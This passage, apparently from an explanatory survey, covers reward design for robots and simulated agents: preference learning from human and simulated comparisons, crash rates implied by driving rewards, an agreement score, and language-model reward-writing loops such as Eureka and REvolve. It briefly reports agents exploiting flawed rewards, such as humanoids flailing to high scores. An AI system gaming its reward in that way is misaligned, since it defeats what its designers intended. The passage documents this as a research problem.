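Nine years later, in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues trained two of the same robots on people's judgements, and the results fell far short of those from the true reward. They reused ratings that Kharyal and colleagues had collected from seven people for Reacher and six for Hopper, each of whom had rated between 113 and 159 clips. Muslimani and colleagues paired every clip with every other clip that the same person had rated differently, which gave about 9,900 comparisons per person for Reacher and 5,700 for Hopper. They then fitted a separate reward network to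 each person's comparisons and trained policies on it.

They fitted the networks in two ways. One was the usual cross-entropy loss, which has no upper limit. The other was their own loss, Soft-TAC, which replaces each pair's penalty with

$$1 - y \tanh\big(R(A) - R(B)\big)$$

where *y* is 1 if the rater chose A and −1 if the rater chose B. The penalty can never exceed 2, so a few mistaken answers cannot dominate the fit. Kharyal and colleagues had already trained policies on a sample of 100 ratings per person, using their own ranking method and an earlier rating method. All four attempts can be set beside the true reward.

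| Training signal | Reacher | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −3.5 | 2,540 |
| Comparisons, Soft-TAC (Muslimani and colleagues) | −23.3 | 1,011 |
| Comparisons, cross-entropy (Muslimani and colleagues) | −30.6 | 991 |
| Ratings, ranking method (Kharyal and colleagues) | −27.7 | 1,410 |
| Ratings, earlier method (Kharyal and colleagues) | −44.6 | 724 |

The scores for the different losses are far closer to each other than to those in the top row. On Hopper, the standard reward includes one point for each step the robot stays up, so a robot that stood still for a full 1,000-step run would score about as much as the policies trained on comparisons.

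On Reacher, all four learned rewards produced policies that performed worse than the average clip the raters had watched. Each clip covered a whole 50-step run, and the rated clips had an average return of −13.3. The best clip scored −2.9, so the raters had seen excellent behaviour and could have rated it highly.

The contrast with 2017 likely arose because these labels were offline, though neither group tested this by repeating the experiment with online labels. The clips came from a policy being trained on the true reward, so they show ordinary failures and successes but none of the strange behaviour that a policy may discover when it maximises a flawed learned reward. When such behaviour appeared, nobody could correct the reward. Inconsistent raters are a less likely cause, because when Kharyal and colleagues replaced the human ratings with ones computed from the true reward, their policies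 did only slightly better.

The two experiments differ in other ways too. The thousands of pairs in the 2026 experiment came from at most 159 clips per person, whereas 700 comparisons can cover up to 1,400 different clips. The 2017 figures leave out the torque penalties and come from single runs. Clips lasted 15 to 60 steps in 2017 and up to 200 steps for Hopper in 2026.

Clip length matters because the network must divide a clip's total value among its moments, and the raters' choices don't determine how. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten simulated manipulation tasks with offline comparisons, lengthening the clips while keeping the amount of recorded behaviour about equal. When the policy learned from the predicted value of each moment, performance dropped steeply by the time clips reached about 16 steps and stayed low for longer ones. Performance was much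 more stable when the policy learned from the value of the whole clip.

Their method also limits the damage that offline labels can cause. It trains the policy to imitate the recorded clips, with more weight on those with high predicted reward, rather than to search freely for behaviour that the learned model scores highly. The policy therefore stays close to behaviour that the comparisons cover. With 500 synthetic comparisons, it completed the tasks 78% of the time, against 57% for plain imitation of the recordings. With only 50, the advantage shrank to about 5 percentage points, and some rival methods did worse than plain imitation. However, a policy tied to its recordings cannot perform much better than the best of them.

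Engineers have good reasons to want offline labels to work. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* that online labelling keeps people in the loop throughout training and may expose users or hardware to unsafe behaviour while the policy explores. A simulated Hopper can fall thousands of times to produce fresh clips, but an exoskeleton can't do that with a patient inside.

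### Programs that stand in for raters

Much of the evidence about learned rewards comes from programs that answer in place of people. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, observe that most preference research in robotics uses such programs because human answers are too expensive. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review that found researchers had tested fewer than half of the methods proposed between 2012 and 2024 on anyone other than themselves.

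Having a program answer the comparisons instead of a person saves time as well as money. Lee and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 comparisons for one run of a manipulation task, and they ran each setting ten times. At the 2017 contractors' pace of roughly 1,000 answers an hour, one such setting would take a person up to 200 hours. Because the program's answers come from a known reward, researchers can also measure how well the policy satisfies it, which they can't do with a person whose true reward is unknown.

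The simplest simulated rater never makes a mistake, so it is a poor model of people. Lee and colleagues therefore built B-Pref, a benchmark with six simulated raters, each of which differs from a perfect rater in at most one way.

| Simulated rater | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stoc | errs at the rates that the Bradley–Terry model predicts |
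| Mistake | gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | declines to answer if neither clip contains enough good behaviour |
| Equal | calls a tie if the two totals are close |
| Myopic | weights the end of the clip most, with each earlier step counting 10% less |

They tested two learning methods, PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method, on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. PEBBLE usually did better, especially on manipulation. Both often performed poorly with the Stoc and Mistake raters, which give some wrong answers. Allowing for one random answer in ten, much as Christiano and colleagues did, improved PEBBLE only marginally.

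On four-legged walking, the harder of the two tasks, Skip and Equal, the raters that sometimes declined to pick a winner, taught the robot surprisingly well, better than the Oracle, which always picks one. Forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips trains the network to treat one as better when the difference hardly matters. An engineer who collects comparisons should therefore offer "tie" and "can't tell" buttons, as the 2017 interface did, and should not press raters to guess.

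These results seem to clash with Skalse and colleagues' theory, in which a rater's errors reveal how far apart two clips are in value. The Stoc rater errs at exactly the rates the theory requires. But the theory assumes unlimited comparisons, and when comparisons are limited, wrong answers can do more harm than the extra information does good. Zhu and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that the Oracle's lack of noise can make true preferences harder to learn. A perfect simulated rater may thus make a method look better than it would with people in one respect and worse in another.

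The few recent tests with real people suggest that simulated feedback is a fair guide to which method works better. Kharyal and colleagues found that their ranking method beat the earlier rating method with human ratings, as it had with simulated ones. Taranovic and colleagues asked ten people outside their team to make 50 comparisons each on two tasks, pressing a button and opening a door. One of the two versions of their method came first on each task, as with simulated answers.

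Simulated answers predicted less reliably how well a policy would do. On the button task, the two versions succeeded 56% and 57% of the time with human answers, compared with 82% and 80% with simulated ones. On the door task, they did better with human answers, succeeding 86% and 82% of the time compared with 65% and 70%. Plain imitation also did worse on the button in the human test (45%, down from 69%) and better on the door (74%, up from 48%), so the two tests may have differed in more than who gave the answers. Both human studies are small. In both, people judged a fixed set of clips, so neither shows how real raters compare with simulated ones when questions continue throughout training.

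### What the labels cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36, or five hours at the US minimum wage. A day of training on a rented machine with one graphics processor cost about $25. Learning the reward had already reduced the human judgement needed roughly a thousandfold, compared with asking a person to score everything the policy did. Because the costs of comparisons and computing were now similar, they argued, reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns.

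That estimate covers only the time spent answering, not the time spent writing the instructions, building the interface and teaching the raters, who each had to play the Atari game for five minutes first. The pace may also be hard to match. In the study by Kharyal and colleagues, people who judged both robots rated about 270 clips in a session of roughly an hour, including instructions, practice and questionnaires.

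How much the system learns from a given labeling budget depends on which pairs it shows. The 2017 method trained three reward networks and asked about the pairs on which their predictions disagreed most, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Lee and colleagues found that choosing pairs by disagreement beat random choice on their four-legged robot, even though more of the selected pairs were ties.

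Online labelling also requires coordination, because people have to be available while the policy trains. The 2017 contractors signed up for slots in a spreadsheet, and Hopper's learning curve was irregular because one person departed from the schedule. At the estimated $36 per run, two more human-labelled runs of all seven Atari games would have cost only about $500 in wages and would have matched the three runs of the other conditions. Finding raters and keeping them on schedule may have been a greater obstacle than paying them.

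With a written reward, an engineer who changes the learning algorithm or the robot's starting position can train again using the same formula and pay only for the computing. Human comparisons from the first run can also be reused, but they are now offline labels, collected from a policy that behaved differently, and the new policy may learn unwanted behavior similar to the endless rally.

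## Lunar Lander and driving, where the terms are known but not the weights

A driverless car should make progress, avoid collisions, obey the law, save fuel and keep its passengers comfortable. These terms are easy to list, but the reward also needs weights to set the trade-offs between them, such as how many metres of progress make up for one collision. Most engineers start by guessing the weights.

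### Weights set by trial and error

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward by trial and error, which means training a policy, watching what it does, changing the reward and training again. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) found the same habit in a review of 19 publications on driving policies. Eight of the author teams described how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the policy satisfied them.

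Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people, mostly graduate students with some training in the field, design a reward for a game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The designer sets four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving one point for each step without hunger and zero otherwise would have captured the goal exactly, and the available algorithms could learn from that reward. 97% of the participants wrote something more elaborate, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in some layouts.

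One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Each number looks sensible alone, but together they make the best policy standing at the water forever, hungry, collecting 0.3 per step. If the food is nine steps away, a trip there allows about ten steps of eating before thirst returns. That gains about 7 points over standing at the water, but the walk back, hungry and thirsty, loses nearly 12. Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by asking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The designers of the wiping arm that never finished had the same problem.

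Trial and error can also produce a reward that suits the algorithm the engineer tested it with better than it suits others. Booth and colleagues trained a simple algorithm on 5,196 versions of the Hungry Thirsty reward, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8, and ranked the versions by how well the agent did. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. One version scored about 13,000 with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,000 with 0.8. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had already tried one that did clearly better with at least one standard algorithm.

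Hungry Thirsty is a toy problem, and the participants had only an hour, but one of its difficulties is common in robotics. 83% of the rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, and only 47% when they were in opposite ones. A weight that corrects a robot's behaviour in one room may likewise spoil it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people tune the weights for one environment at a time. Their method assumes that each set of weights produces nearly the best behaviour in its own environment, infers which underlying rewards would fit all the sets, and plans with their average. In user studies with a grid world and a seven-jointed arm, people took 51% less time than when they tuned one set of weights for all the environments together. In new environments, the gap between the resulting behaviour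 and the best possible was also 70% smaller. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features.

Another way to help the designer is to look early for situations in which the current weights may fail. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that searches for these situations and prompts the designer to revise the weights there. In a simulated lane-merging task with six known terms, this improved the car's behaviour in unseen situations more quickly. Neither method needs anyone to compare clips, but both need someone who can adjust weights and judge the result.

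### The crash rate implied by a driving reward

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for a written reward, most of which need only the formula and a description of the task. They applied the checks to the 19 driving publications, ten of which they examined in detail.

| Question to ask | Finding or example |
|---|---|
| Does a term reward a way of driving instead of an outcome? | 13 of 19 papers, for example by penalising lane changes |
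| Does the reward rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| What crash rate does the reward imply is acceptable? | for all 9, a higher rate than that of drunk teenage drivers |
| Does the trained policy exploit a loophole? | a racing car kept to the middle of the track and took poor lines |
| Is an outcome missing? | without a term for comfort, the car may accelerate and brake harshly |
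| Do two terms count the same outcome? | penalties for collisions and for repairs both count damage to the car |
| Did the designers tune the reward by trial and error? | all 8 teams that described their process |
| Is the description of the task complete? | 9 of 10 papers left something out |

Failing any of the first four checks reveals a fault in the reward, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

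To check the ranking, Knox and colleagues imagined one car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and another that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate gave the car that crashed a higher return. In one motorway reward, for example, a car at the top speed of 80 km/h earned 1 point per time step and lost 10 for a collision, so ten steps at that speed offset the penalty for a crash.

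A reward can rank these two drives correctly and still make crashing far too cheap. To find the implied crash rate, add a successful trip and ask what probability of success, *p*, would make driving and staying put equally good:

$$R(\text{stay}) = p\,R(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,R(\text{crash})$$

One of the two rewards that passed the ranking check was for crossing a road junction. It gave 1 point for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A car that waits out the 20-second limit therefore gets −1. If *p* is the chance of crossing safely, and we ignore the small time penalty during the crossing, then crossing and waiting earn the same on average when −1 = *p* − 10(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 9/11, or about 82%. Crossing therefore earns more on average than waiting even if nearly 18% of attempts end in a crash.

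Knox and colleagues converted such probabilities into the distance driven per crash and compared them with rough estimates for American drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver would score higher by driving than by staying parked. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

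The same equation can set the penalty. Suppose the engineer would accept one crash in 100,000 crossings. With −1 for waiting and 1 for success, the penalty for a crash must be about 200,000, not 10. Comparing clips would not produce this number, because every sensible rater prefers the parked car to the crash, and that preference fits a penalty of 20 as well as one of 200,000. The broken glass and the dirty table posed the same problem. To determine the penalty, raters would have to choose between staying parked and taking a risk of crashing that is too small for a clip to show.

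Such a heavy penalty could teach an untrained policy, which crashes constantly, never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the driving improves. They also propose stating every term in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Late braking that frightens a passenger but hurts nobody is harder to price, and people's comparisons may be more useful for such outcomes. Knox and colleagues warn against blindly trusting a learned reward in a car, and recommend applying the same checks to it.

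### A score for agreement with people's choices

A single pair of drives can show that a reward is wrong but not how often it is wrong. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a score for this, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. It is a version of Kendall's rank correlation, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree. Someone first compares pairs of clips. The engineer then calculates the return of each clip under the written reward and counts how often the clip with the higher return is the one the person preferred:

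$$\text{score} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

Here *P* is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and *Q* is the number they rank in opposite ways. *X* counts pairs tied only under the reward, and *Y* counts pairs tied only in the person's judgment. If 12 of 15 pairs are ranked the same way, 3 are ranked in opposite ways and none are tied, the score is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6. Full agreement gives 1, complete disagreement gives −1, and a reward that ranks clips at random scores about 0. If the 3 disagreements were instead ties under the reward, the score would be 12 divided by the square root of 15 × 12, or about 0.89.

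The score counts every disagreement equally. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten is therefore worth 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. These four options form six pairs. The reward ranks the other five correctly and scores 0.67, although its one mistake would put a dangerous car on the road. An engineer therefore needs to check which pairs the reward gets wrong, as well as the score.

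Calculating the score requires no training, so the reward isn't tied to one algorithm. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change the score. The clips need to show varied behaviour, because a reward may rank ordinary driving correctly but fail on anything unusual. Muslimani and colleagues got variety by recording policies partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 such clips correlated closely with scores based on 1,200.

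They also asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of Hungry Thirsty rewards. Participants picked the reward that trained the better policy 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the scores. But the ranking of clips came from the game's true measure of success, so the scores contained no human error. A real expert's ranking would be less reliable and take time to collect.

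An engineer who doubts a written reward can use the score to test it before replacing it. If the reward disagrees with people's choices, the engineer can check whether different weights on the same terms would remove the disagreements. If so, the engineer can keep the terms and change only the weights. If no weights would work, either a term is missing or people's choices are inconsistent, and only a missing term is a reason to look for a richer reward.

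### Eight weights for a lunar lander

In 2026, Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the score helps people set weights from scratch. They used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must touch down between two flags. Its reward has eight terms. Four track changes in the craft's distance to the pad, speed, tilt and number of legs on the ground. The other four cover main engine use, side engine use, crashing and landing safely. The standard weights range in size from 0.03 for the side engines to 100 for five of the terms, so setting them all equal does not work.

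One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of clips from the video alone. Eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, each saw 15 of those pairs and adjusted the weights to match the expert's choices. After every change they saw the return of each clip, and six of them also saw the agreement score. The researchers then trained policies on each person's final weights and measured how often the craft landed on the pad. They also fitted weights directly to all 148 comparisons, using either the cross-entropy loss or Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the agreement score.

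| Source of the weights | Success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Five people without the score | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Six people with the score | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Learned with cross-entropy, ten attempts | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Learned with Soft-TAC, ten attempts | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Standard reward | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The groups were small, and success rates varied widely within each. Four of the five people without the score produced weights that never led to a landing on the pad, while the fifth person's weights worked 99% of the time. One more person with weights that good would have doubled the group's average. Among the six who saw the score, three had success rates of 99% or more, and the others had 60%, 17% and 0%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but it rests on only 11 people. The weights learned with cross-entropy were just as uneven. Their average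 of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.17 over ten attempts is possible only if five attempts always succeeded and five always failed.

Weights learned with Soft-TAC did significantly better than weights chosen by people without the score, and about as well as weights chosen by people who had it. People who saw the score still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for people without it. Comparing clips is easier and requires no knowledge of reinforcement learning. The test was a little unfair to the participants, though, because they saw 15 comparisons and the learning algorithm used 148. The uneven results also matter less here than they would for an elegant backflip, because a missed landing pad is easy to detect. An engineer could fit several sets of weights, train a policy on each and keep one that lands.

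The standard reward outperformed all of these, yet its agreement score was 0.62, while the 20 sets of learned weights scored between 0.80 and 0.88. One participant's weights scored 0.62 and produced a policy that landed the craft every time, while another's scored 0.68 and produced one that never did. There are two likely reasons why the score didn't track landing success. First, the expert also compared failures, and preferred a quick crash to one delayed by hovering that wasted fuel. A reward can rank those clips wrongly and still rank a good landing first. Second, the score measures how a reward ranks finished runs, not how well it guides a policy that is still learning to land. An engineer who replaced the standard reward because of its low score would have cut the success rate from 100% to between 50% and 70%. If a policy already does its job, a low score is a good reason to examine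 the disagreements but not enough reason to discard the reward.

### Fast, aggressive and timid racing

Muslimani and colleagues then tried the method in *Gran Turismo 7*, a detailed racing simulator for the PlayStation. They wanted to produce three driving styles by changing only one or two weights in an existing reward.

For fast driving, the researchers recorded 56 runs by the game's built-in drivers. A program turned the lap times into 1,429 comparisons, always marking the faster run as preferred. The only weight to learn was the one on progress along the track. They then trained policies to drive all 552 of the game's cars.

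| Reward | Weight on progress | Agreement score | Average lap | Cars with an unfinished lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | not reported | 276.0 s | 5.0 |
| Learned with cross-entropy | 0.5 | 0.965 | 277.7 s | 11.0 |
| Learned with Soft-TAC | about 7 | 0.97 | 270.7 s | 1.2 |

The two learned rewards agreed with the lap times almost equally often, although one weight was about 14 times the other and the resulting laps differed by 7 seconds. The weights differed because the two losses treat pairs that contradict the reward differently. In a simplified example from the same paper, the reward is a single weight multiplied by an item's value. Four comparisons correctly favour the higher of two neighbouring values, and one wrongly favours 2 over 4. Under cross-entropy, the best weight is about 0.53, because a larger weight increases the loss on the wrong comparison more than it reduces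 the loss on the four correct ones. Soft-TAC caps the penalty, and its weight kept rising throughout training, to 2.3. In the racing data, a few pairs in which the reward contradicted the lap times kept the cross-entropy weight low in the same way.

The Soft-TAC weight also worked on a track that was not in the comparisons, beating the standard reward by about half a second per lap. A weight on a known term can carry over to a new track because progress means the same thing on every track.

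For the aggressive and timid styles, experts watched videos of 79 races, divided into small groups that used the same car, and ranked the races in each group from most aggressive to most timid. The researchers used the resulting 118 comparisons to fit the weights on overtaking and collisions. They then searched the policies saved during training for the one that showed each style most clearly, and did the same for the standard reward. The table gives averages for a three-lap race in which the car starts last of 20.

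| | Learned, aggressive | Standard, most aggressive policy | Standard, most timid policy | Learned, timid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on overtaking | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Penalty for collisions | nearly 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 2.4 |
| Overtaking attempts | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 24.1 | 9.3 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Times off the track | 7.9 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Final place (0 is first, 19 is last) | 16.6 | 16.0 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

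The learned weights produced two clearly different driving styles. Some of the difference comes from the choice of policy, since under the standard reward alone the most aggressive policy had twice as many collisions as the most timid one. The aggressive weights did not lead to more overtaking or a better final place. The experts treated collisions as a sign of aggression, so the fitted reward stopped penalising them, and the car mostly learned to hit its opponents more often. To get bold but clean racing, a team would have needed to ask the experts a different question.

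The timid weights had an agreement score of −0.27, so the reward gave the opposite ranking in most of the comparisons that the researchers had used to fit it. The researchers had not allowed negative weights, so the reward could leave overtaking out but not penalise it, and its fixed terms probably still gave bolder drivers higher rewards. The trained policy was timid anyway, so the agreement score predicted its behaviour poorly, as it had with the lander.

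These experiments show that comparisons can recover weights on terms an engineer has already written, but not that they can teach a style nobody could write down. The labels for fast driving came from lap times. The experts who judged the other styles saw no measurements, but the researchers had described aggression in advance as more collisions, off-track driving and overtaking attempts, and the two weights they fitted were for collisions and overtaking. Those weights could not have represented a preference for a graceful line through the corners.

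## Humanoid walking, where language models write the reward

Tuning a reward by trial and error is slow, but since 2023 language models have been able to do much of the work. A model can write a reward as a short program, with its terms and weights, and revise it if the results are poor. Producing a plausible formula is no longer hard for most tasks in simulation, but experiments with simulated humanoids show that it is still hard to tell which formula has produced the desired behaviour.

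### How the loop works

The system that Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in *Eureka* (2023) set the pattern for most later ones:

1. An engineer gives a language model a description of the task, such as making a humanoid run as fast as possible, and the code that defines what the simulator measures. The engineer leaves out any existing reward.
2. The model writes several reward programs, usually weighted sums of terms. Eureka asked GPT-4 for 16 at a time.
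3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each program.
4. A separate score rates each policy. For the humanoid, it was the distance covered per step.
5. The system keeps the best program and returns it to the model with its score and a record of how each term changed during training. The model writes a new batch, and the loop repeats.

The model uses the record to decide which parts of the reward to change. If a term hardly changes during training, for example, the algorithm is failing to improve it, and Ma and colleagues suggest in the prompt that the model rescale, rewrite or drop it. When they gave the model only the score, without the record, results on nine tasks fell by 28.6% on average.

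The score in step 4 can be much simpler than the reward in step 2. When a robot arm has to open a cabinet, the score is 1 if the drawer has moved past a set point and 0 otherwise. An untrained arm would hardly ever get a 1, so it would have almost nothing to learn from if this score were its reward. The reward has to guide the arm toward opening the drawer, for instance by increasing as the arm approaches the handle.

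### Eureka against expert-written rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards matched or beat those written by the tasks' designers on 24 of the tasks, or 83%. The average improvement was 52%, with Eureka's gain over training on the score alone capped, for each task, at three times the gain from the designers' reward.

The learning algorithm's settings were tuned to work well with the expert rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. Eureka also had an advantage, because it could try up to 400 rewards per task and keep the one with the highest score, and the final comparison used that same score.

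Eureka also worked well when it started from an expert's reward. On a selection of two-handed tasks, the rewards it produced this way beat both the expert's reward and those Eureka wrote from scratch, even where the expert's reward was poor. Ma and colleagues suspect that people usually know which quantities matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. This is consistent with the practitioners' struggle to weight the lunar lander's eight terms.

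### Fourteen methods in one benchmark

Many similar systems followed, and they were hard to compare because each used its own models, tasks and training budget. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, introduced a benchmark called BIRD that rebuilds 14 methods as settings of one program. The researchers compared six of the methods on 21 simulated tasks, including pressing buttons, feeding a person and walking. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search trained 40 policies, except for one method that trained four.

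Five of the methods received measurements from the benchmark during the search. The sixth, RDA, used a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, to judge video frames of each policy. The method from *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) did best on three of the four task groups, and RDA did best on the humanoid tasks. Otherwise, no method consistently beat another.

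The choice of reward made a large difference within a single search. In one round on a button-pressing task, the best of eight rewards produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never did. The details of the search mattered less. The researchers tested 30 design choices, some from earlier papers and some of their own, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

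- keeping the policy from the point in training where it earned most from its own reward, instead of the final policy
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- selecting rewards by whether the policy completed the task
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt

The researchers then improved RDA by trial and error on four tasks, adding five simple design choices. The improved version outranked every earlier method without using the benchmark's score to select a reward. A version that selected rewards using the benchmark's measurements did even better. The two versions ranked in the same order when the researchers left out the tuning tasks.

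In most cases, the winning programs' similarity to the rewards written by the benchmarks' designers stayed about the same or fell slightly over five rounds. This similarity had almost no correlation with performance (−0.08 and 0.08 on the two groups of tasks tested). Evidently, quite different formulas can teach the same behaviour. The researchers think later rounds brought diminishing returns because the model mostly adjusted weights and seldom changed a reward's structure. An engineer who knows which terms to include but not how to weight them can leave the weighting to the model, provided there is a trustworthy way to score the results.

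### High scores without walking

HumanoidBench, one of the four groups, supplied a walking task and a tunnel-crawling task. The benchmark's designers wrote a *reference reward* for each. The walking reward multiplies terms for an upright posture, a speed close to 1 metre per second and small motor commands. None of these terms describes how the legs should move.

Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but they flailed their way forward, and raters judged all 9 unnatural. There were only two raters, both authors of the paper, although they did not know which method had produced each clip. Of their 73 naturalness ratings on the two tasks, 70 were the lowest possible.

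Reinforcement learning often finds strange solutions, so the researchers checked whether training was to blame. Two policies they scripted without any learning earned comparable reward, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place, so the reference reward was at fault. The language model never saw that reward, but most of the methods used it to choose which programs to keep, so they kept a program if it produced flailing that scored well.

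None of the methods, including letting a vision-language model choose, produced policies that were consistently both successful and natural on the humanoid tasks. Video is also an unreliable guide to success when success depends on something like contact force, and this problem matters more for care robots.

For simpler tasks, such as pressing a button, the score is often enough because few people mind how the robot's elbow moves. Across all the tasks with naturalness ratings, raters judged that 75 clips largely or fully completed the task, and only 11 of those looked clearly unnatural.

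Hazra and colleagues call the reliance on a score a chicken-and-egg problem, because anyone who can design a good score could arguably design a good reward just as easily. That isn't true of the cabinet, where the score takes one line and the reward takes more thought. But the argument holds when success depends on how a movement is done, since a score for natural walking would need the same missing terms as a reward for it.

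### Correcting a gait in words

Ma and colleagues had run into this difficulty in 2023, because their score for running measured only forward progress. In one experiment they replaced the score with a person who watched each policy and typed comments. The person complained that the humanoid moved like a duck, with its torso very low, so GPT-4 added a reward for height and a penalty for a low torso. The next policy hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then added a penalty for using the legs unevenly but removed the low-torso penalty, and the person had to ask for it back.

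Twenty students then compared the resulting policy with the one Eureka had selected for speed. A large majority preferred the policy trained with comments, although it ran a little slower.

Writing the comments required no knowledge of reinforcement learning, but someone who has it should still read the code. A label in the code describes the new term as a penalty for not using both legs equally, but the formula adds the positions of two joints and penalises any difference between the sum and 1. The robot could therefore hold one joint at 1 and the other at 0 without penalty, which does not seem to be equal use.

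### Comparisons that select reward code

People can also compare the policies that different reward programs produce, and the system can keep the programs whose policies win. Hazra and colleagues built REvolve this way. In each of seven generations, GPT-4 wrote 16 reward programs, either by changing one term of an earlier program or by combining terms from two. Ten people each compared 20 pairs of clips, 30 to 40 seconds long, and ticked boxes to say what was good and what needed work. REvolve converted their choices into Elo ratings, as in chess, and passed the ticked comments to GPT-4. BIRD ran REvolve with the benchmark's measurements in place of people.

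Every reward starts with a rating of 1,500. If *s* is the rating, the expected result for A against B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}$$

A win raises A's rating by 32 × (1 − *E*), and a loss lowers it by 32 × *E*. A reward rated 1,600 has an expected result *E* of 0.64 against one rated 1,500, so it gains about 12 points by winning and loses about 20 by losing. This rating system is the Bradley–Terry model on another scale. The choices here determine one number for each program, whereas for the backflip Christiano and colleagues had to fit a network that assigns a value to every moment.

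A new group of raters compared the best finished humanoid policy from each method. The automatic versions in the table selected rewards by a written score, which was the average forward speed if the humanoid stayed up for the whole run and zero if it fell.

| Source of the reward | Elo rating | Implied win rate against the expert reward |
|---|---|---|
| REvolve, human feedback | 1,586 | 74% |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1,557 | 70% |
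| REvolve, automatic | 1,514 | 65% |
| Eureka, automatic | 1,434 | 54% |
| Expert | 1,407 | – |

Human feedback helped both methods. The 29-point gap between REvolve and Eureka with human feedback is small, implying a win rate of only 54%, and each method had just two runs. Surprisingly, rewards selected by people also did better on the written score than rewards selected by that score. The ticked comments may explain this, because they gave GPT-4 more information than a speed and a few statistics did.

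Hazra and colleagues argue that REvolve needs far less human data than learning a reward, citing a collection of 650,000 video clips as a reference point for training a reward model. Earlier results do not support so large a difference. REvolve used about 1,400 comparisons, more than Hopper's backflip needed, and the clips were much longer. It also needed much more computing. Each humanoid generation occupied 16 graphics processors for about a day, so seven generations took about a week.

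In-context preference learning (*ICPL*), from Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), is a version that needs fewer human comparisons. In each of five rounds, a language model writes six rewards, and a person watches the six resulting policies and picks the best and the worst. The model then sees the reward programs for those two policies and writes six more for the next round. Finding the best of six takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four, so five rounds take 45. Choosing among the five round winners adds four, for a total of 49.

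When a program made the comparisons in place of a person, ICPL matched or beat conventional preference learning on nine tasks with less than a thirtieth of the comparisons. When limited to 49 comparisons, the conventional methods failed on most tasks. But they started with no information about the task, while ICPL's language model had a description and the simulator's code. On the two easiest tasks, the language model wrote a correct reward before receiving any feedback. Comparisons helped on harder tasks, where the rewards improved from round to round. Yu and colleagues also used ICPL to train a humanoid to jump like a real person, a task with no obvious score. Human choices led to a policy that bent both legs and landed stably.

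*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) also uses models for most of the comparisons, in the racing simulator from the previous section. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a vision-language model describes pairs of clips, a language model picks the better driver in each pair, and a Bradley–Terry ranking selects the winning reward. A person then comments on the winner. Starting from written instructions, the system produced drivers competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing policy, as well as new driving styles.

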